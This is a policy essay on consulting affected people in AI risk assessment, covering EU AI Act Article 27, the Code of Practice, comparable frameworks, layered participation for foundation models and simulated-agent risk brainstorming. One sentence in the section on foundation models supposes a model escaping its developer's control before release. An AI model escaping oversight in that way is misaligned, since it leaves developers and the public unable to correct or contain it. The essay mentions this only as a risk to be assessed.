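The duty starts on 2 December 2027, a date set by the Digital Omnibus. Public authorities whose systems are already running by then have until August 2030, unless they significantly change a system's design first. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, from November 2026, announced a draft questionnaire that deployers will have to use once it is final. The questionnaire follows the structure of Article 27, which doesn't mention consultation.

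### A benefits agency with and without consultation

Suppose a public agency receives 20,000 claims for housing benefit a month and wants software to score them. The agency would pay most claims at once, but an officer would check the 6,000 with the highest scores, delaying those payments by three weeks. The table shows what staff might write on their own and what they might learn from claimants during a trial.

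| Required item | Staff working alone | What claimants could add |
|---|---|---|
| How the agency uses the system | Officers check the claims with the highest scores | Nobody can correct a claim while it is waiting for a check |
| Period and frequency | Every working day for three years | People whose hours change have to claim again each month, so the software scores them more often |
| Affected groups | Claimants, especially older and disabled people | People with irregular hours, and their children |
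| Specific harms | Late payment | Missed rent, then a letter threatening eviction |
| Human oversight | An officer reviews every flagged claim | Identical refusal letters suggest that some officers simply accept the score |
| Response and complaints | An online form | A phone line, and part payment during a check |

Claimants' comments could also change what the agency measures. If the software flags 30% of the 20,000 monthly claims, it could be flagging half of the 2,000 from people with irregular hours and 28% of the other 18,000. The overall rate wouldn't show this difference. Staff could find it in their own records, but only if they thought to look at irregular earners separately.

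Both versions cover all six items, and the lack of consultation wouldn't make the first one unlawful. Many agencies may struggle to produce even the first version. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), found that many of those who develop, sell or use high-risk AI don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically. Riehle (2026) reports in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* that these findings came from interviews in fields that included public benefits. Some help exists, such as ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which two human rights organisations wrote mainly for public authorities.

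Listening to claimants achieves little if nobody has to act on what they say. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and the model gave higher scores to parents without Dutch nationality. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, some of them after the model had selected them. In 2017, the national ombudsman published a critical report on families' complaints, but the affair continued until the government resigned over it in January 2021.

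### The Code of Practice

Article 27 doesn't cover a company just because it develops a frontier model. The nearest equivalent for these developers is the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. It lists ways to gather information about a systemic risk, including interviews, surveys and community consultations on how models affect people. It also suggests ways to monitor a model after release, including regular dialogue with affected stakeholders. Both lists are only examples, so a developer can read the scientific literature and interview experts instead of consulting the public. A developer that does consult the public doesn't have to reply to the comments it receives.

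The Code was drafted through a more open process than any it requires of developers. Thirteen independent experts led the work, with input from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, small firms, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Participants mostly represented organisations, so someone like the housing benefit claimant could influence the text only if a campaign group took up the issue.

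### How other instruments compare

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations that plan a risky use of personal data to assess its effects and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. EU data protection regulators advise organisations to record their reasons if they decide not to consult, or if they go against the views they hear.

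The benefits agency would almost certainly need a data protection assessment as well. Under the Digital Omnibus, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it can copy relevant parts of that assessment into its fundamental rights assessment. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from the Catalan data protection officers' network DPD en xarxa, has a heading for the "Opinion of data subjects" in its data protection part. Consultation under the GDPR could therefore inform both assessments, but it may be too narrow, since claimants might not mind how the agency handles their payslips and still be unable to pay the rent if their money comes three weeks late.

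| Instrument | Binding? | Whom it covers | What it asks | Must the organisation answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR assessment | Yes | Organisations planning risky uses of personal data | Seek people's views "where appropriate" | No, though regulators advise recording reasons |
| US NIST framework | No | Any organisation | Collect and consider outside feedback | No |
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | Yes | Federal departments that automate decisions about people | State whether they will consult outsiders | No, but they must publish the assessment |
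| Council of Europe method | No | Public bodies and companies | Involve people whose rights are at stake | No |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends giving affected communities ways to report problems and appeal against results. It also recommends consulting them during assessments, but only as far as an organisation's own tolerance for risk requires. An organisation with a high tolerance for risk can therefore decide that it needn't consult them.

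American attempts at firmer rules have not produced lasting requirements. Ullstein and colleagues point to a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that directed federal agencies to engage with affected communities. They also describe the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would require developers to "meaningfully consult" stakeholders when assessing an algorithm's effects. Members of Congress have introduced versions of it since 2019, but none has passed.

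Canada's questionnaire gives departments a small reward for consulting. It produces a risk score that places a system in one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. Consultation counts towards a separate mitigation score, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points has its risk score cut by 15%. This would lower a score of 58% to about 49%, moving the system from the third level to the second. The department earns the points for consulting whether or not it follows the advice.

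The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its assessment method, HUDERIA, in 2024. Stakeholder engagement is one of the method's four main parts, alongside analysing the context, assessing the effects and planning mitigation. Consultation is more central to HUDERIA than to the other instruments, but the method is only guidance. The Council's AI treaty does bind the countries that ratify it. They must ensure that risk assessments consider the perspectives of people whose rights may be affected, again "where appropriate", but each country can choose how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies.

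### Should consultation be a legal duty?

Without a legal duty, few organisations consult the people affected, and those that do can ignore the results. Ullstein and colleagues call the AI Act a missed opportunity, because technology companies haven't managed to build lasting ways for local people to influence their products across the countries they serve. OpenAI, for example, did not name any test it would change after the 2023 public ranking of AI risks. Mantelero (2025), a legal scholar, argues for assessments that combine expert evaluation with participation by the people whose rights are at stake.

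Public participation has a longer history in environmental law. In 2008 a US National Research Council panel reviewed the research on participation in environmental decisions and concluded that it improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions when officials do it well, but can make matters worse when they do it badly.

Opponents of a duty to consult can point to cost and delay. If the benefits agency spent €20,000 on workshops, interpreters and payments to claimants, that would be about 8 cents for each of the 240,000 claims it handles in a year. For a start-up with one customer, the same sum could be several months of an engineer's salary. American environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. The minimum public comment period on a draft was 45 days, less than 3% of that time. Replying to comments and defending lawsuits took more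 time, so the full delay from consultation was longer, but it can't explain most of the wait by itself. Even 45 days could matter to a developer that releases a new model every few months.

A duty could also turn consultation into a formality. Ullstein and colleagues cite warnings about "participation washing", in which an organisation involves people mainly for show. An organisation can easily avoid the GDPR's duty by deciding that consultation isn't appropriate, and because it doesn't have to publish its assessment, outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

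EU environmental law has a partial remedy. An authority that approves a large project such as a motorway can still reject every objection, but it must publish a summary of what the public said and how it dealt with those views.

A similar duty seems justified for the public bodies that Article 27 already covers. These bodies have to write an assessment anyway, and someone claiming housing benefit can't take the claim to a competing agency. Parliament's exemption for small firms would deal with much of the concern about cost. The case is weaker for a private company whose customers can easily leave, although the people its system affects aren't always its customers.

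Changing Article 27 would take new legislation, but the AI Office is still working on the questionnaire and accepting comments until 15 January 2027. It could add a question about whom the deployer consulted and what changed as a result. The question couldn't require anyone to consult, but an agency that hadn't would have to tell its regulator.

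## Can participation work for a general-purpose model?

A consultation about one clinic's chatbot can start with that clinic's patients and nurses. A frontier model affects far more people, in ways nobody can list in advance, and its developer may keep it secret until release. Critics also doubt that lay people know enough to judge the worst risks. These difficulties rule out some kinds of participation but not others.

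### A model for every use

Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that affected communities can't meaningfully shape a model meant for almost every purpose. They reviewed how developers had involved outsiders, such as by having people rate answers, collecting rules from the public and inviting experts to attack a model. In nearly all cases, participants gave advice and the developer decided what to do with it.

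Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling". They blame it partly on companies, which have little incentive to share control, and partly on the need for rules that cover every use. Such rules have to be abstract, which makes it hard for people to apply what they know. A high-school teacher may struggle to say whether a model should prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions, but can say a lot about an AI tutor in their own classroom. This second problem would remain even if a university or government ran the model.

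Suresh and colleagues propose involving people closer to where they meet the technology. They describe three layers, named after the parts of a floor:

- **Foundation:** the general model, which its developer trains and maintains.
- **Subfloor:** shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care, run by bodies such as non-profits, unions or local governments.
- **Surface:** a particular tool in a particular place, such as one hospital.

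One example is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts a summary for the patient's record. It has to understand many accents and dialects, and some patients won't want it in the room. The developer of the general model doesn't know which mistakes matter most in maternity care, and a single hospital has too few recordings of less common dialects to test the software on them.

At the subfloor, patient organisations could pool recordings from their communities and decide which risks to check. An organisation in a mainly Black community might ask Black midwives what can go wrong in maternity care, while one for Asian-American immigrants might focus on mental health. The organisations could together adapt a shared speech model and audit it regularly. At the surface, each hospital would decide with its patients whether to use the tool at all, how patients can refuse it, and who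 checks a summary before it enters the record. The foundation's developer would have to respond to problems that the patient organisations and hospitals reported.

Clinics like the hypothetical one considering a medical chatbot would benefit from sharing the work. If nurses need three minutes to write and grade each of 1,000 test questions, one test takes 50 hours. Thirty clinics working separately would need 1,500 hours in total, while a shared test would take 50, plus some time for local checks. Together, the clinics could also threaten to change supplier more credibly than one clinic could alone.

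Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that more layers make it harder to establish who is responsible for a harm. A subfloor that covers too much could also become another remote central body. The layers also do little about the risk that someone uses a frontier model to attack a power grid, or that a model escapes its developer's control before release. Those risks have to be assessed at the foundation, where participants have the least influence.

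### Unpaid work and borrowed approval

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, point out that people already take part in building AI, often without pay or consent. For example, anyone who solves a picture puzzle to prove they aren't a bot may be labelling data for a company. Consultation can also be exploitative. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, and Sloane and colleagues warn that these can become performances whose results the experts ignore, while the developer can still say it consulted the residents.

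*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces this problem back to British colonial rule in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and so made outside control look like local consent. Birhane and her colleagues admire a recent project in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves to improve machine translation for African languages, and produced benchmarks covering 39 of them. But they worry that companies with more data and computing power could now use the results for products that bring the speakers little benefit. This warning comes partly from inside the industry, since all six of Birhane's co-authors worked at Google or DeepMind.

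The best way to make participation work for a general-purpose model is to give participants the power to refuse. In 2018 Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then kept the recordings from companies because they wanted any resulting technology to benefit Māori people first. Their refusal mattered because they had something companies wanted. Patients who give their opinion of a chatbot have much less to withhold, so before they start, they need a commitment about what their advice can change.

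Sloane and colleagues recommend paying participants, designing each consultation for its setting and budgeting for lasting partnerships. Payment addresses the complaint about free labour, but a company can pay participants well and still ignore them.

Birhane and colleagues add that consultations run by private companies can't replace democratic politics. A company's panel could reasonably help decide when a medical chatbot should refer someone to a nurse, but it would have no authority to accept a risk of catastrophe for everyone else.

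### Why AI companies rarely ask the public

*Going public* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, draws on interviews with nine people who worked in commercial AI labs and three experts on participation. The interviewees named 19 participation methods they had used or heard of, but their companies rarely used any of them. The most common was consultation, which sometimes involved specialists in law, education or health but no members of the public. One interviewee said that the specialists signed non-disclosure agreements and that the company owned their work.

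Participation took time and money that product teams didn't have. "Your goal is to ship product," one interviewee said. The staff who wanted to involve the public often worked apart from the teams that could act on the results, and it wasn't always clear who was responsible for participation. Some were also afraid of doing it badly, because critics might accuse them of consulting for show, and a few wondered whether it would be better not to consult at all.

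Another interviewee would have spent more time on public engagement had they not already known that the company's language model needed serious improvement in truthfulness. A developer that already knows of many faults may gain little from finding more, though it could still ask the public which ones it must fix before release.

The interviews took place in 2022 and early 2023, before the larger consultations by OpenAI and Anthropic, and 12 people are too few to represent the industry. But those consultations haven't removed the obstacles, since companies still compete to release models quickly and decide for themselves what to do with the public's advice.

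### Can lay people judge a rare catastrophe?

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts who should decide when an AI system is too risky. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average rating was −1.43 for leaving the decision to AI companies alone and 1.08 for panels that include companies, governments, academics and affected people. Support for taking input from the people most affected averaged 1.04, compared with 0.66 for the general public. Some experts cautioned that both groups often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

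That is a fair objection to asking a citizens' panel for the probability that a model helps someone start a pandemic. But the experts also agreed that reliable ways to estimate such risks are lacking (1.23). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little about AI safety, and that those who know least about it worry least. It's hard to say whether learning about safety makes people worry or worry leads them to learn about it, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

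A panel could leave estimating the risks to experts and decide what to do about the estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 272 experts divided their probability for each risk among several levels of severity, for the next five years and under two scenarios. A panel that saw the full range of their answers would know how far the experts disagreed.

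A survey of 933 Australians came close to this division of labour by including the probabilities in its questions. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. Forecasters with good records put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, so even their lowest estimate exceeds the 1% risk that half the respondents would refuse.

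However, those forecasts cover all AI until 2100, so a developer can't use the comparison to make decisions about a single model. The survey also found that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, which kills about 150 people a year. Noetel's figure of 4,000 times that risk would mean about 600,000 deaths a year, but it depends on forecasts of a catastrophe that may never happen, while the aviation figure comes from actual crashes.

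Other polls are less useful because they don't ask people to give anything up. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely American voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would turn down such a guarantee when the question mentions no downside, and developers don't know how to provide one. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that most Americans oppose developing human-level AI until someone proves it safe and controllable. Both organisations campaign or advise on AI policy, though their results point in the same direction as the other surveys.

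People may also find extinction hard to think about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to a reluctance to think about death and a tendency to underestimate exponential growth. People seem able to weigh risks closer to everyday life and explain their reasoning. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents read a scenario about using AI in legal disputes. On five-point scales, they rated its risks as medium in severity (3.02) but fairly large in reach (3.62), then explained the trade-offs behind their willingness to accept those risks.

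Lay people can judge how much risk is acceptable, but their judgment may not settle what a developer should do. Suppose a panel would accept a 0.5% chance of a disaster, and experts' estimates for a new model range from 0.1% to 10%. The panel would also have to say how confident it wants the developer to be that the risk is below 0.5%. This is also a question about values, because it determines who loses if the experts are wrong.

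### Who is missing?

Most of the large consultations so far have been national, online or in English. Birhane and colleagues note that the people left out are typically the worst-off, such as those who can't read well, have no spare time or don't know the right people. A larger panel wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a panel of 1,000 people recruited worldwide in proportion to population would include about two from Benin.

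The answer can depend heavily on who participates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that asked whether people agreed with the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed, while in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Some of the gap may come from the different dates, but a developer that consulted only the students would have heard a minority view.

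Meta and Stanford University brought together thousands of people from around the world to consider questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young admires the scale but adds that such large panels often produce very abstract advice. The subfloor may be a better place for groups that a general panel would miss, because an organisation of deaf patients, for example, can concentrate on the uses that affect its members.

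People who have never used a model can still assess some of its effects. A shopkeeper who receives convincing scam messages knows the harm they do, whether a person or a model wrote them. But somebody has to try a model to find out how it answers in the shopkeeper's language. Using the model would cost less than paying the participants. If 200 people each asked 50 questions, the model would cost about as much as a month of the clinic's chatbot, while paying each person $15 for the day would cost $3,000.

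### Secret models and frequent releases

The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted someone to check a system against its risk thresholds before release (1.46) and again with every new version (1.30). Public consultations are hard to run that often. Alongside the survey, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran an open consultation on the same subject. It lasted nearly ten weeks, and 45 people took part, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. Two consultations of that length would have filled most of the time between the releases of Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November.

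A developer could instead ask the public to help set a standard in advance, then have outside evaluators test each version of the model against it. Suppose patients and nurses agree that a medical chatbot may give at most one seriously unsafe answer per 1,000 questions. If an evaluator asks 3,000 typical questions and gets no seriously unsafe answers, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the model meets the standard (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The evaluator can repeat the test with fresh questions whenever the model changes, without reconvening the patients and nurses.

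This also allows for some secrecy. A panel wouldn't need to see a working attack to decide how long hospitals should have a powerful hacking model before the public gets it. If the decision did depend on secret details, a few members could read them under a confidentiality agreement, but then they couldn't explain their reasons to the people they were supposed to represent.

Standards go out of date when a model gains an ability nobody had considered, or when opinion changes. According to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), the share of Australians who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026. A panel would need to meet again at fixed intervals, and sooner if evaluators found something unexpected. None of this helps with models that a company uses internally unless the company has to tell someone outside that they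 exist.

### Can AI agents stand in for people?

Some researchers hope to reduce the cost of finding risks by simulating the people who might name them. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tested this on companion chatbots, which offer users conversation and company. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model starts with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator. Each role suggests others who affect the system or feel its effects, until the list stops growing or reaches a set number of rounds.
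2. An AI agent plays each role. The agents propose risks and pass them along a network, so each one sees only the ideas of the agents that feed into it. In a "small-world" network, closely related roles form clusters with a few links between them.
3. The software ranks the risks by the position of the agents that proposed them. One ranking favours agents that connect otherwise separate groups.

For comparison, 45 AI practitioners had listed 244 risks in eight workshops. Zhou and colleagues matched these to the risks the AI methods produced, and five outside experts rated them. On a five-point scale of novelty, the small-world network with the ranking that favours connecting agents scored 3.48, about 1.1 points above a single language model. An agent playing a parent received the top novelty score for suggesting that users might rely too heavily on the chatbot.

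The evaluation can't show that the agents found dangers people had missed, because it used only the 108 practitioner risks that matched something an AI method had produced. The other 136, more than half, had no match. Over-reliance was also already a known concern, since Americans had ranked it first in the 2023 consultation for OpenAI.

A second trial tested whether the agents' ideas help people think of more risks. Forty chatbot users, most of them young people from non-Western backgrounds, worked in eleven teams. Five teams received a list of risks from the practitioners, and six received one from the agents. Each team then built on its list by repeatedly asking what would happen next.

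| Average risks per team | Practitioners' list | Agents' list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order consequences | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the agents' list found more social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4), while the others found slightly more privacy and security harms. The result is promising for an afternoon workshop, but there were so few teams that one or two talkative ones could account for much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues counted and sorted the risks without rating how serious or plausible they were. They also didn't test a list written by affected people, which might have worked better than either.

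Simulated participants can't report facts that nobody has written down. An agent playing a patient might predict that people will ignore advice to phone the clinic, but it can't report that nobody on this clinic's phone line speaks the patient's language. It also has nothing at stake, so it can't accept a risk on behalf of the person it imitates. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents may caricature marginalised groups, and that organisations must not give regulators the output in place of evidence from real people. They recommend the tool for preparing workshops. It could, for instance, suggest a pharmacist the organisers had forgotten to invite.

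### When could participation change an assessment?

Participation can alter a risk assessment only if some answer from participants would lead to a different decision. The organiser should therefore say beforehand which decision is open and what it will do with each answer. A developer planning a medical service in a new language could promise to keep it off until its rate of unsafe responses falls below a limit set by patients and nurses who speak that language. If they set the limit at 0.5% and an outside evaluator measures 2%, the service stays off, or a nurse checks its responses first.

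The panel would need to know how uncertain the 2% figure is and what patients do now when they can't reach a nurse. It would also need to be able to reject the service altogether. Its members should include people who wouldn't use the service but would suffer from its mistakes. Afterwards, the developer should publish the panel's advice and its own response, and let the evaluator report whether the developer kept its promise.

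A legislature, or a regulator accountable to it, should make decisions about risks that reach far beyond a model's users, such as a large cyberattack. Panels could still inform those decisions by showing how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk, as long as the government has the power to impose the delay.
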